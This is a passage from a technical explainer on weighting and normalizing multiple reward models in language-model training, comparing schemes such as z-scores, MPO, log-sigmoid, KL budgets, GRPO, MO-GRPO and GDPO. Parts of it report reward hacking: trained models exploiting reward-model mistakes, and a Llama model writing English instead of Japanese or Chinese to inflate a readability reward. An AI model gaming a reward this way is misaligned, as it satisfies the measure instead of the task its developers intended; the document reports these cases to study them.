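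Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) give the clearest measurement in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*. They trained 60 reward models from the same base model on the same 100,000 or so pairs, varying the labels, the training objective and the random seed. With the Bradley-Terry objective, softening the labels by about 4 per cent on average shrank the typical reward gap to between 82 and 90 per cent of its hard-label size. Across all five objectives the range was 78 to 93 per cent, and accuracy stayed within one percentage point. Shuffling the same softened labels among pairs from the same source was alone enough to lower the Bradley-Terry figure from 90 to 82 per cent. If a harmlessness model's gaps shrink to 82 per cent, a nominal weight of 0.3 has the effect of a weight of about 0.25 on the hard-label model.

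Mistaken labels also shrink the gaps, but unevenly. If annotators accidentally mislabel one in ten comparisons, a true gap of 1 point appears as 0.78 and a true gap of 3 points appears as 1.8. The first shrinks by 22 per cent and the second by 39 per cent, so no single scale factor can correct both.

Adding or removing a regularization penalty between versions of a reward model can change the spread of its scores, even if the training comparisons stay the same. The layer that produces the score multiplies the language model's internal state, a long list of numbers, by a set of learned weights, so a state of larger magnitude gives a more extreme score. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that Bradley-Terry training makes these magnitudes vary too widely, which they identify as the main source of overfitting. They penalize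 any batch of training examples whose scores don't sum to zero, which restrains extreme scores.

Few measurements isolate the effect of training length or the base model on the spread of rewards. If the argument about hard labels is right, longer training should widen the gaps on pairs a model already ranks correctly. Lambert notes that developers usually stop after one pass through the data to avoid overfitting, but he doesn't measure the effect on spread. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compares many base models by benchmark performance, which doesn't show how large a point is for each model.

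The spread of rewards can change even when the reward model stays the same. Razin and colleagues prove that one reward model can give widely different rewards to one language model's responses and nearly identical rewards to another's. A point means the same thing for both language models, but the second model's responses differ by fewer points.

### Checking a reward model before weighting it

A developer can learn most of this from a few thousand scored responses. The language model that the weights will steer should generate them at its usual settings, and every reward model should score the same responses. To examine a helpfulness reward model, *InfAlign* (2024) scored 100 responses to each of 10 prompts and found that the pattern of scores differed from prompt to prompt. For setting weights, more prompts with fewer responses each would cover more of what users ask.

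The next step is to separate the spread of scores within prompts from the spread between prompts. The within-prompt variance is the variance of each prompt's n scores, calculated with n − 1 in the denominator and averaged over prompts. Its square root is a typical within-prompt spread. The between-prompt variance is the variance of the prompts' mean scores minus 1/n of the average within-prompt variance, which corrects for chance variation in the means. In the door and recipe example, the within-prompt spread is 0.7, while the standard deviation of all four scores is 4.1. Only the within-prompt spread describes differences that a weighted sum can act on, since the language model never chooses between a door answer and a recipe answer. Repeating the calculation for each topic shows whether the scale changes with the type of prompt.

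Dividing by n − 1 instead of n matters when n is small. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) reports the share of variation in checklist scores that lies within prompts. On medical prompts, the measured share rose from 9.2 per cent with two responses per prompt to 17.3 per cent with 32. Dividing by n would produce a similar rise, because with two responses it gives half the variance that dividing by n − 1 gives.

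A standard deviation can also hide the shape of the tails. If 99 responses have a standard deviation of 0.5 and one broken response scores 40 points lower, the standard deviation of all 100 is about 4. The developer should read the highest and lowest responses, and compare the standard deviation with the distance between two percentiles, such as the 10th and 90th. The developer should also check how many responses tie. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had two commercial language models rate each response ten times and averaged the ratings, but 27 per cent of within-prompt pairs still tied with one model and 36 per cent with the other.

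Finally, the developer should collect pairs of responses to the same prompt whose scores differ by about one point, and read them without seeing the scores. For a Bradley-Terry model, annotators should prefer the higher-scoring response in about 73 per cent of such pairs. Thirty pairs are enough to show the developer what a one-point difference looks like but too few to test the figure, because chance could put the number of pairs in which annotators prefer the higher-scoring response anywhere from 17 to 27. With 200 pairs, the expected number is 146, give or take 13, which is enough to rule out a model whose points are only half as large as they should be, since the expected number for that model is about 124.

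Pairs with a range of score gaps allow a more precise test. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on feedback from real conversations, fits the formula σ(a·d + b), where d is the score gap, to half of a set of pairs. It then checks the formula's predictions on the other half. When the order within each pair is random, b should be near zero, and the slope a gives the number of log-odds units in one raw point. For the company's two harmlessness models, a slope of 1 for the old one and 0.5 for the new one would show that only the numbers had changed. The slopes would also help convert the stored weight.

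If both of the company's original models pass this test, the weights of 0.7 and 0.3 mean that a helpfulness gap on which annotators split 73 to 27 counts as much in the weighted sum as a harmlessness gap on which they split 91 to 9. People could decide whether they accept that trade by reading a few pairs of each kind, since few could judge it from the percentages alone.

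## Choosing a normalization

A developer who doubts that two reward models use comparable units will often normalize their scores before applying the weights. Most normalizations have the form:

r̃_i = (r_i − m_i) / s_i

m_i and s_i come from a reference sample, a set of prompts and responses that every reward model has scored. Subtracting m_i shifts all of a reward's scores equally, so it can't change which response has the highest weighted sum. Dividing by s_i changes the effective weight on the raw score from w_i to w_i/s_i. Choosing a normalization of this form therefore mostly means choosing s_i, which determines what "equal weights" means.

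### Three responses, three winners

Suppose two reward models score three responses to the same prompt, and each reward has a weight of 1. In the reference sample, the first reward has a standard deviation of 2 and a range of 20, and the second has a standard deviation of 1 and a range of 2.5.

| Response | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Raw sum | Sum after dividing by standard deviations | Sum after dividing by ranges |
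|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | **10.0** | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Q | 8 | 1.5 | 9.5 | **5.5** | 1.0 |
| R | 4 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 | **1.2** |

One point of reward 2 offsets one point of reward 1 in the raw sum, two points after division by the standard deviations, and eight points after division by the ranges. Q overtakes P when this exchange rate exceeds 1.33, and R overtakes Q when it exceeds 4. The two normalizations give different rates because the rewards have differently shaped distributions. Reward 1 has a few extreme scores, so its range is ten standard deviations, while most scores for reward 2 lie towards the two ends, so its range is only 2.5 standard deviations.

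The arithmetic doesn't determine whether P, Q or R is the right answer. A developer who divides by the standard deviations but wants the raw trade-off can multiply each weight by its s_i, which gives 0.67 and 0.33 after rescaling the weights to sum to one. If the developer divides by the ranges instead, the same trade-off needs weights of 0.89 and 0.11. Any trade-off is therefore still available with fixed divisors, but the weights that produce it depend on the divisors. The choice still matters to a user who leaves the slider in the middle, because equal weights produce different trade-offs under different normalizations.

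### Dividing by a standard deviation

A z-score uses the reference sample's mean as m_i and its standard deviation as s_i. A weight then sets how much one standard deviation of a reward counts relative to one standard deviation of the others. *MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for combining separately trained language models, lists several earlier systems that use z-scores, including Rewards-in-Context.

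Multiplying a reward model's scores by a positive constant or shifting them by a constant does not change their z-scores, provided that the developer recalculates the mean and standard deviation. If the company had used z-scores, the doubled standard deviation of its replacement harmlessness model would have canceled the doubling of its scores, and the weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would have kept their effect.

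A reward's standard deviation measures how much it varies in one sample, which need not reflect how much that variation matters. For example, if a check is pass or fail, dividing by the standard deviation makes a pass worth 2 units more than a fail when half of the reference responses pass, and about 10 units more when 99 per cent do. The check's effective weight is therefore about five times larger in the second case. Z-scoring also magnifies a learned reward that barely varies, along with any noise in its scores.

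The choice of standard deviation also matters. Calculating it over all the scores at once gives the pooled spread, which combines differences between responses to the same prompt with differences between prompts. The differences between prompts don't affect the choice between responses, but they increase the pooled spread and so reduce the model's effective weight. Suppose a harmlessness model's scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each prompt, and its average score varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 3. Variances add, so the pooled spread is √(1² + 3²) ≈ 3.16. Dividing by 3.16 instead of 1 cuts the effective weight of harmlessness by about two thirds.

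Those differences may also be arbitrary, because Bradley-Terry training leaves the prompt-only shift C(x) undetermined. Another harmlessness model could predict exactly the same human choices with no spread between prompts. Its pooled spread would be 1, so it would have 3.16 times the influence at the same nominal weight. Pooled z-scoring removes a shift that is the same for every prompt, but a shift that varies by prompt changes s_i.

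The distortion is probably smaller in real reward models than in this example. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that differences between prompts account for 34 to 64 per cent of the variance in reward. At those shares, pooled z-scores would give a model 81 to 60 per cent of the effective weight it would get if its scores were normalized by their within-prompt spread. If the helpfulness model were at one end of this range and the harmlessness model at the other, their relative weight would be off by a factor of about 1.35.

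Using the typical within-prompt spread as s_i for every prompt fixes this. Some training methods instead divide by the standard deviation of each prompt's group of responses, so the rate at which one reward trades off against another differs from prompt to prompt.

### Ranges and ranks

Min-max normalization sets m_i to the lowest reference score and s_i to the distance between the lowest and the highest:

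r̃_i = (r_i − r_i,min) / (r_i,max − r_i,min)

A weight is now the value of going from the worst response in the sample to the best. This is easier to explain to a user than a standard deviation, because the developer can show the two responses. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) describes how Rewards-in-Context uses the lowest and highest rewards differently, to turn each weight into a target reward.

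Like z-scores, min-max scores don't change when a reward is rescaled or shifted by a constant. Their weakness is that s_i depends on only two responses, the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring. In the earlier sample of 100, the broken response raised the standard deviation about eightfold, but it raises the range about sixteenfold, from roughly 2.5 to 41, which cuts the reward's effective weight by a factor of about sixteen.

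The range also grows with sample size. For normally distributed scores, it averages about 3.1 standard deviations with 10 responses, 5.0 with 100 and 6.5 with 1,000. If all the rewards have similarly shaped distributions, a larger sample lowers their effective weights by about the same factor, which acts like a larger β. If one reward has a longer tail, the balance between the rewards also changes. Developers can use the 5th and 95th percentiles as endpoints instead, but some responses will then fall outside the range. Clipping their scores to 0 or 1 can give a poor response and a terrible one the same score.

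Ranks remove even more information about units. The normalized reward is the share of the reference sample that a response equals or beats:

r̃_i = F_i(r_i), the proportion of reference scores at or below r_i

Any strictly increasing transformation of the reward leaves F_i(r_i) unchanged, so it doesn't matter whether the model outputs log-odds, probabilities or stars out of five. Each weight is the amount the weighted sum changes when its reward rises from below the whole reference sample to the top of it.

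But ranking discards the sizes of the gaps. If P, Q and R are ranked only against each other, P gets 3 and 1, Q gets 2 and 2, and R gets 1 and 3. With equal weights, all three tie at 4, however large the original gaps were.

With a large reference sample, F_i is a smooth curve, so the derivative rule applies. The slope of F_i at a given score is the density of reference responses there. For normally distributed scores, the effective weight is therefore about 7.4 times as large at the mean as it is two standard deviations away. The normalized scores of responses three and six standard deviations below the mean differ by less than 0.002, so an alarming answer and a catastrophic one get nearly the same harmlessness score. Above the score of the best reference response, the slope is zero, so further improvement doesn't raise the normalized score.

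Computing ranges or ranks over all prompts at once also brings back the pooled-spread problem. A mediocre response may rank highly only because C(x) is large for its prompt.

### Using a policy to set the scale

Some normalizers are based on what a particular policy earns. Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, learn several reward functions from demonstrations by different experts. For each reward f_i they also obtain a policy π_i that imitates the expert, and they divide by the absolute value of its return:

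f̃_i = f_i / |J(π_i)|

The return J(π_i) is the total reward the policy earns in an average episode, with later rewards discounted. One unit is therefore the return of the imitating policy. Calculating it takes almost no extra computation, because training that policy already produces the returns. Peschl and colleagues normalize because their method infers weights from an expert's choices, and if a reward's values were very large, a single choice could rule out most of the candidate weights.

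Dividing a reward by the imitating policy's return cancels the reward's scale, because doubling the reward also doubles the return, but it doesn't cancel a constant shift. Suppose the policy has an undiscounted return of 2 over 50 steps. Adding 0.16 to the reward at every step raises that return to 10. Every other 50-step episode also gains 8, so comparisons between them stay the same, but the divisor is five times larger and the effective weight is a fifth of what it was. A shift that brings the return close to zero makes the effective weight very large.

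Dividing Bradley-Terry scores by a policy's average score gives a divisor that depends on C(x), the constant that Bradley-Terry training leaves undetermined for each prompt. MORAL's rewards partly avoid this problem because their training compares e^f with the probability that the current policy gives to each action, which fixes a level for f.

*MPO* uses the reference policy in a normalization operator that has quite a different effect:

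𝒫(r_i)(x, y) = r_i(x, y) − β · log E[exp(r_i(x, y′) / β)], with y′ drawn from π_ref

The subtracted term is an average over the reference policy's responses, so it depends on the prompt but not on the response y. Subtracting it therefore can't change the optimal policy when the weights are fixed. A lemma in the paper shows that, for weights chosen in advance, the optimal policy is the same weighted geometric average of specialist policies as for the raw rewards.

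In the locked-door example, the operator doesn't change the gap between the answers' scores. Suppose the reference policy gives the two answers equal probability and β is 1. The operator turns their harmlessness scores of −1.0 and 1.5 into −1.89 and 0.61, which are still 2.5 points apart. If a new model doubles the raw scores to −2.0 and 3.0, the operator gives −4.31 and 0.69, which are 5 points apart, so harmlessness still has twice the effective weight.

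The operator aligns the rewards' levels, though Wang, Gui and colleagues describe it as putting them on a shared scale. After the shift, the average of exp(𝒫(r_i)/β) over the reference policy's responses is exactly 1 for every reward, so no reward can have all its scores below all of another's. This is useful in max-min training, which tries to raise whichever average reward is lowest. If every harmlessness score were ten points below every helpfulness score, training would respond almost entirely to harmlessness. Subtracting each prompt's lowest score, which the paper reports from earlier work, is also a shift that depends only on the prompt, so it too makes no difference when training on a fixed weighted sum.

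### The log-sigmoid transformation

The log-sigmoid transformation of Wang and colleagues, from the 2024 paper on transforming and combining rewards, does change the trade-offs. It starts from a definition of the goal. Call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response to the same prompt, and let p(good | x, y) be the probability of that. The target policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that depends on how likely the response is to be good:

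π_target(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · p(good | x, y)^(1/β)

Training on a reward u with a KL penalty leads to π_ref(y | x) · exp(u/β), up to rescaling. The two policies match if u = log p(good | x, y). In a Bradley-Terry model, the probability of beating the reference response is σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)), where r_ref(x) is that response's score. The transformed reward is therefore:

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

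The transformation's slope is 1 − σ(r − r_ref), the probability that the reference response would win. An extra point of reward therefore has almost its full weight far below the reference, half at the reference, and almost none far above it. This is why the step from 99 to 99.9 per cent changed the transformed reward so little in the earlier example.

With several rewards, adding the transformed values is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If judgements of the different qualities are independent given the prompt and response, the sum is the log of the probability that the response is good in every respect. Wang and colleagues compare a response that beats the reference 90 per cent of the time on each of two qualities with one that wins 45 per cent of the time on one quality and 99 per cent on the other. The raw log-odds have the same sum for both responses, so training on that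 sum favours neither. With β at 1, training on the transformed sum raises the probability of the balanced response relative to the other by a factor of about 1.8.

Subtracting r_ref removes any shift that depends only on the prompt, but it doesn't remove the scale. Doubling every score changes the probabilities, so the method depends on reward models whose scores are in units of log-odds.

This sum has no weights, so the choice of reference responses determines how much each quality counts. Suppose the references for the locked-door prompt score 0 on both qualities. The cautious answer then has a 51 per cent chance of being good in both respects, against 24 per cent for the detailed one. If the developer demands more helpfulness by raising the helpfulness reference to 3, the chances fall to 6.2 per cent for the cautious answer and 7.2 per cent for the detailed one, so the detailed answer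 is now preferred.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on public datasets of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They trained a small reward model for each quality, then trained a language model on either the sum of transformed rewards or a weighted sum of raw ones. For the raw sum, they tried weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported the best result, which used a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness. So for the transformed sum, they raised the helpfulness reference from the starting model's median score to its 75th percentile. They counted a response as a win if a separate, larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both qualities.

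The transformed sum won more often at every distance from the starting model. The gap was widest at large distances, where the model trained on raw rewards had begun to exploit the reward models' mistakes. The method also helped when the researchers picked the best of up to 191 responses without further training. Since that leaves little room for exploitation, they attribute the gain mainly to requiring both qualities at once. The test favours the method somewhat, because it counts only responses that score above both medians, which is close to the goal used to derive the transformation. A user who would accept slightly less harmlessness for a much more helpful answer might rank the two models differently.

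The reference has to be a reward that the language model can reach but not easily exceed. If it is too low, most responses are on the flat part of the curve and training stops improving them. If it is too high, the slope is close to 1 everywhere and the method becomes an ordinary sum with equal weights. In a test on helpfulness alone, using a reference of zero for all prompts gave worse results than the raw reward. Subtracting a reference without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected, because shifts that depend only on the prompt cancel out.

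### Stating preferences without reward units

Another approach is to express the preference in something other than reward points. Abdolmaleki and colleagues give each objective a KL budget, written ε_k. At each update, their method finds the action distribution q_k that improves objective k the most while staying within a KL divergence of ε_k from the current policy:

q_k(a | s) ∝ π_old(a | s) · exp(Q_k(s, a) / η_k)

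Here Q_k(s, a) is the expected total future reward for objective k after action a in situation s. The number η_k serves the same purpose as β, but the method calculates it from the budget. If a reward becomes 20 times larger, so does η_k, and q_k stays the same. The method then fits one new policy to all the distributions q_k.

When the budgets are small, a short calculation shows what they mean. The KL divergence between q_k and the old policy is roughly V_k/(2η_k²), where V_k is the variance of Q_k between actions in the same situation, averaged over situations. Setting this equal to ε_k gives:

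1/η_k ≈ √(2ε_k) / √V_k

So the method in effect divides each objective by its spread within situations, which corresponds to the within-prompt spread, and gives it a weight proportional to the square root of its budget, √ε_k. Abdolmaleki and colleagues use budgets of 0.01 and 0.002 to favor the first of two objectives. By this approximation, those budgets, which are in a ratio of 5 to 1, act like weights in a ratio of about 2.2 to 1.

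The method recalculates the spread as the policy changes, so the exchange rate between two objectives can change even when their budgets stay fixed. If the available actions hardly differ on an objective, that objective still gets its full budget, and the method magnifies the small differences until it uses the budget up. Abdolmaleki and colleagues warn that large budgets can destabilize early training, when the estimates of Q_k are unreliable.

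Experiments by Abdolmaleki and colleagues support the claim about scale. On a task where a simulated humanoid must run while saving energy, they compared hypervolumes, which measure how much of the space of reward combinations a set of policies covers. With the original energy penalty, budgets gave a hypervolume 18 per cent larger than weights did. With the penalty multiplied by ten, the hypervolume from budgets was about 2.7 times the one from weights. In a treasure-hunting game that trades time against treasure, the ratio between the budgets largely determined the result, and their overall size made little difference. Weights gave a larger hypervolume on a task of imitating recorded human movement, though Abdolmaleki and colleagues argue that the extra coverage came from policies that neglected or overemphasized one objective. All these tasks involve games or robots, so they don't show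 how well budgets would work for language models.

Hypervolume can also serve as the training goal. Mukherjee and colleagues train several policies together to maximize it and let the user pick one, so nobody has to state weights in advance. With two objectives, hypervolume is an area, and multiplying one objective by a constant multiplies every area by the same amount, so in principle the scale doesn't matter. But their implementation first maps each objective to a range from 0 to 1 using a constant that the developer must tune, and rescaling a reward has the same effect as changing that constant.

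A developer can also show the desired trade-off by example. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, train a language model to match the reward of a human demonstration y_d instead of maximizing the reward:

r_cal(x, y) = −(r(x, y) − r(x, y_d))²

A shift in r that depends only on the prompt cancels in the difference. Multiplying r by a multiplies r_cal by a². With several rewards, the method removes this factor by standardizing each calibrated reward before adding them. If a response can match the demonstration on every reward, the target is the same in any units. Otherwise, the standardization determines which mismatch matters more, and the method has the same problems as z-scores.

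Rita and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using a reward model for human preference and a penalty on length:

| Summaries | Average preference reward | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | 4.14 | 40 |
| Calibrated to demonstrations, preference only | 4.17 | 138 |
| Calibrated to demonstrations, preference and length | 4.23 | 39 |
| Weighted sum with tuned length weight | 4.68 | 50 |

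The tuned weight on length was 0.005 per token, so 200 extra tokens lowered the total reward by one point, even though the weight looks negligible beside the weight of 1 on preference. Calibration matched the demonstrations' rewards more closely than tuning did, without a search for a length weight. In ratings by another language model, both methods came equally close to the demonstrations overall.

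Calibration has limits. In the preference-only row, the model matched the demonstrations' preference reward almost exactly but wrote more than three times as much, because its objective did not include length. The squared difference also penalizes a response as much for scoring above the demonstration as for scoring below it, which discourages the model from exploiting flaws in the reward model but also from making real improvements on the human text. Calibration also requires a demonstration for each training prompt, written by someone who makes the desired trade-off.

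### Comparing the schemes

For a fixed weighted sum, dividing by the within-prompt standard deviation avoids the most problems, as long as the reference sample resembles the responses that the sum will score. Normalization isn't always an improvement, though, because if two Bradley-Terry models have passed the calibration test, their raw points already have a meaning in terms of human choices. Dividing by a spread replaces that meaning with one that depends on the sample.

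In the table, "scale" means multiplying all of a reward's scores by a positive number, with the developer then recalculating any statistics.

| Scheme | Unaffected by | What the weight or setting refers to | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-score, pooled spread | Scale, constant shift | One standard deviation across all prompts | Differences between prompts lower the effective weight |
| Z-score, within-prompt spread | Scale, prompt-only shift | One typical difference between responses to a prompt | Magnifies rewards that barely vary |
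| Min-max range | Scale, constant shift | The step from the worst to the best reference response | One extreme response can change the divisor |
| Rank or quantile | Any increasing transformation applied to all scores | The step from below the reference sample to its top | Hides the size of gaps, especially at the extremes |
| Expert policy's return (MORAL) | Scale | The return of the imitating policy | A shift changes the divisor, which may approach zero |
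| Reference-policy operator (MPO) | Prompt-only shift | One raw point, as before | Leaves differences in scale untouched |
| Centred log-sigmoid | Prompt-only shift | The log-probability of beating a reference response | Needs calibrated scores and a well-chosen reference |
| KL budgets | Scale, shift within a situation | How far an objective may move the policy per update | The implied exchange rate changes during training |
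| Calibration to demonstrations | Scale, prompt-only shift | The rewards of a human example | Needs examples and penalizes responses that surpass them |

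## Where normalization and weights enter the system

Many training methods recalculate their normalization at every step, and they differ in whether they normalize before or after adding the rewards. The order can change which response the weights 0.7 and 0.3 favour, even when the reward models and the responses stay the same. Other systems use the weights to blend the parameters of several language models, or to choose target scores for a single model, and never multiply a reward by a weight.

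### Adding first or normalizing first

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used method of reinforcement learning for language models. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, for example eight, and the reward models score each one. GRPO adds up each response's weighted rewards and compares the total R with the other totals in the group:

A = (R − mean(R)) / std(R), where R = w₁r₁ + … + w_N r_N

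The result, A, is the response's advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely.

GRPO divides the total rewards for a prompt by their standard deviation, σ. Because every total for that prompt is divided by the same number, the trade-off between the raw scores is the same on every prompt. The division changes only how strongly training optimizes the reward on each prompt. It has the same effect on the KL-penalized objective as multiplying the KL coefficient β by σ.

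But a reward whose scores vary widely can then swamp the others. Ichihara and colleagues work out by how much, for rewards with equal weights and a very large group:

Corr(r_i, A) = (σ_i² + X_i) / (σ · σ_i)

Here σ_i is the standard deviation of reward i, σ is the standard deviation of the total reward, and X_i is the sum of reward i's covariances with the other rewards. If two independent rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.10. The first reward's correlation with the advantage is then 1/5.10 = 0.20, and the second's is 5/5.10 = 0.98. The second reward accounts for 96 per cent of the variance in the training signal.

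Their alternative, MO-GRPO (for "multi-objective"), reverses the order. It converts each reward to a z-score within the group and then adds the z-scores. The correlation becomes:

Corr(r_i, A) = (1 + Z_i) / √(K + Y)

If each reward is normalized separately to unit variance and the rewards are added with equal weights, reward i's correlation with the total is Z_i/√Y, where Z_i is the sum of reward i's correlations with all the rewards, including itself, and Y is the sum of all the Z_i. For two independent rewards, both correlations with the total are 1/√2, or about 0.71. These correlations are always equal when there are two rewards, but they can differ when there are three or more. If a developer uses two harmlessness models that agree perfectly and one unrelated helpfulness model, the correlations are about 0.89 for each harmlessness model and 0.45 for the helpfulness model. Separate normalization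 corrects for differences in spread, but it still counts harmlessness twice.

The order can also reverse the result for a single prompt. If the two locked-door answers form a group, with weights of 0.55 on helpfulness and 0.45 on harmlessness, the cautious answer has the higher raw sum, 0.95 to 0.65, because the harmlessness gap of 2.5 points is wider than the helpfulness gap of 1.5. But with only two responses, separate normalization gives the better one 0.71 and the worse one −0.71 on each reward, whatever the gap. The detailed answer then wins because helpfulness has the larger weight.

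### Bandits and translations

Ichihara and colleagues first compared the two orders on a bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly chooses among options whose average payoffs it doesn't know. Each of 50 options had a true quality, and three rewards measured it with random errors whose standard deviations were 10, 1 and 0.1. They made the task harder by subtracting a tenth of the first reward from the second. With groups of eight choices, GRPO learned the second and third rewards slowly or not at all. MO-GRPO learned all three and found a better policy sooner.

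This test suits separate normalization because the reward with the widest spread is also the least reliable. If the program tries all the options equally often, the summed reward from one try correlates at only about 0.3 with the option's true quality. Normalizing each reward first raises the correlation to about 0.9, because the almost error-free third reward then counts as much as the noisy first one. If the narrow reward had been mostly error and the wide one accurate, normalization would have lowered the correlation.

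The translation experiments are closer to ordinary use. Ichihara and colleagues trained three small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Average scores on both were between 0 and 1, but on the test sentences the readability scores varied between two and three and a half times as widely. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then compared the results with translations from the untrained versions, taking both qualities into account:

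| Language model | Training | Accuracy | Readability | Win rate against untrained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| Llama | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |
| Sarashina | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50% |
| Sarashina | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | 50% |
| Qwen | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
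| Qwen | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |

GRPO raised readability and lowered accuracy for all three models. Llama's scores shifted the most because it stopped translating into Japanese. In one example, it wrote in English, "Over the past ten years, our lives have changed a lot because of technology", which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. After MO-GRPO training, Llama translated the same passage into clumsy Japanese, which scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 for accuracy.

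Translation into Chinese went wrong in the same way. The untrained Llama model produced something other than Chinese 14.7 per cent of the time, compared with 68.7 per cent after GRPO and 5.6 per cent after MO-GRPO. Adding a large penalty for text in the wrong language cut the figures to 1.2 per cent for GRPO and 0.6 per cent for MO-GRPO. GRPO's win rate rose from 33.2 to 71.5 per cent, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0. Much of the damage therefore came from a readability score that a model could raise by writing in the wrong language, though separate normalization limited that damage even without the penalty.

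The problem also depends on the model. With a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen, GRPO improved readability in Japanese from 0.66 to 0.69 without reducing accuracy.

One way to keep a weight's meaning constant is to normalize rewards with fixed values. Ichihara and colleagues measured each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on an older set of translations, and used them throughout training. Neither reward dominated, and the results were only slightly worse than with MO-GRPO. They conclude that having a reasonable scale matters more than recalculating it for every group.

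They also warn that fixed statistics may make training unstable when the texts vary. Llama's average readability score, for instance, was 0.43 on news and 0.74 on social media. A developer could correct for these differences by subtracting each group's own mean while still dividing by a fixed standard deviation. Shifts cancel, so the effective weights would stay constant.

### GDPO step by step

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, object to adding rewards before normalizing them for a different reason. Suppose a model writes two responses to a prompt, and each can pass or fail two checks. If one response passes one check and the other passes none, the totals are 1 and 0. If one passes both and the other passes none, the totals are 2 and 0. GRPO normalizes both pairs of totals to 0.71 and −0.71, so the training signal is equally strong in both cases.

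Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), has three steps:

1. Convert each reward to a z-score, A_i, using the mean m_i(x) and standard deviation σ_i(x) of the group of responses to prompt x.
2. Multiply each normalized reward by its weight and add the results: A_sum = w₁A₁ + … + w_N A_N.
3. Subtract the mean of A_sum over the whole batch of prompts and divide by its standard deviation over that batch.

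Before the third step, a response that passes both checks gets 1.41 and one that passes a single check gets 0.71. MO-GRPO stops after the second step and uses equal weights. GDPO's third step applies the same divisor to every response in the batch, so it preserves the balance between rewards but cancels the overall size of the weights. Weights of 2 and 1 therefore give the same training signal as 1 and 0.5. Some training runs failed to converge without this step.

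Normalizing each reward separately doesn't recover every distinction lost by adding the rewards first. Liu and colleagues consider three responses, where two pass only the first check and one passes only the second. Each response's total reward is 1, so GRPO gets no learning signal. They expect GDPO to give a non-zero signal, but with equal weights the two normalized rewards are exact opposites and cancel. Unequal weights produce a non-zero signal under both methods.

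In one experiment comparing GDPO with GRPO, small language models learned to call software tools. The reward for a correct call ranged from −3 to 3, and the reward for correct formatting was 0 or 1. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO averaged 32.8 per cent accuracy and 80.7 per cent correct formatting, compared with 30.2 and 76.3 per cent for GRPO. A version of GRPO that subtracted the mean but did not divide by the standard deviation reached 29.3 per cent accuracy and never formatted an answer correctly.

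Skipping the division doesn't change the exchange rate between the two rewards, so it can't explain that failure. A more likely cause is the groups in which every call is equally correct and only the formatting differs. Ordinary GRPO scales those small formatting differences up to the same range as the differences in other groups, but without the division they stay small compared with the correctness differences elsewhere.

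### Changing the length weight

If weights express priorities, lowering one should make its objective matter less in the finished model. Liu and colleagues tested this by training a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems. One reward was 1 for a correct answer, and the other was 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and tried four weights on length. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the results were:

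| Length weight | Too long, GRPO | Too long, GDPO | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 0.2% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 51.2% | 54.4% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.8% | 52.1% | 53.8% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 3.9% | 53.3% | 54.7% |

Before training, 85.6 per cent of responses were too long and accuracy was 55.4 per cent. Halving the length weight barely changed the share of overlong responses, even though GDPO normalizes the rewards separately. Lowering the weight from 0.75 to 0.5 reduced the share slightly under both methods. The share rose clearly only at 0.25, and the model still kept more than 95 per cent of its responses within the limit.

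Liu and colleagues attribute this to a difference in difficulty. A model can meet the length limit by stopping sooner, but it has to reason better to get more answers right. In a related run with a smaller model, the length reward approached its maximum within about 100 training steps, while correctness fell at first. They argue that a model often maximizes the easier reward unless the weights differ enough to offset the difference in difficulty. Similarly, a wide range of weights selected policy Q in the earlier table of six policies.

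GDPO's normalization also counteracts a cut in the length weight. As overlong responses become rarer, the length reward's spread shrinks and its effective weight rises. In a group of 16 responses, a nominal weight of 0.25 acts like 0.48 if half are too long and like 1.0 if only one is. This can't be the main reason the cut had little effect, though, because GRPO was just as insensitive to it and doesn't normalize rewards this way.

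Their remedy is to give the length reward only to correct answers. With a weight of w on length, the raw totals change as follows:

| Response | Original reward | Conditioned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 1 + w | 1 + w |
| Correct but too long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong but short | w | 0 |
| Wrong and too long | 0 | 0 |

Under the original reward with equal weights, a short wrong answer scores the same as a long correct one. The conditioned reward gives no credit for brevity when the answer is wrong, so the same w now sets the size of a bonus for brevity among correct answers.

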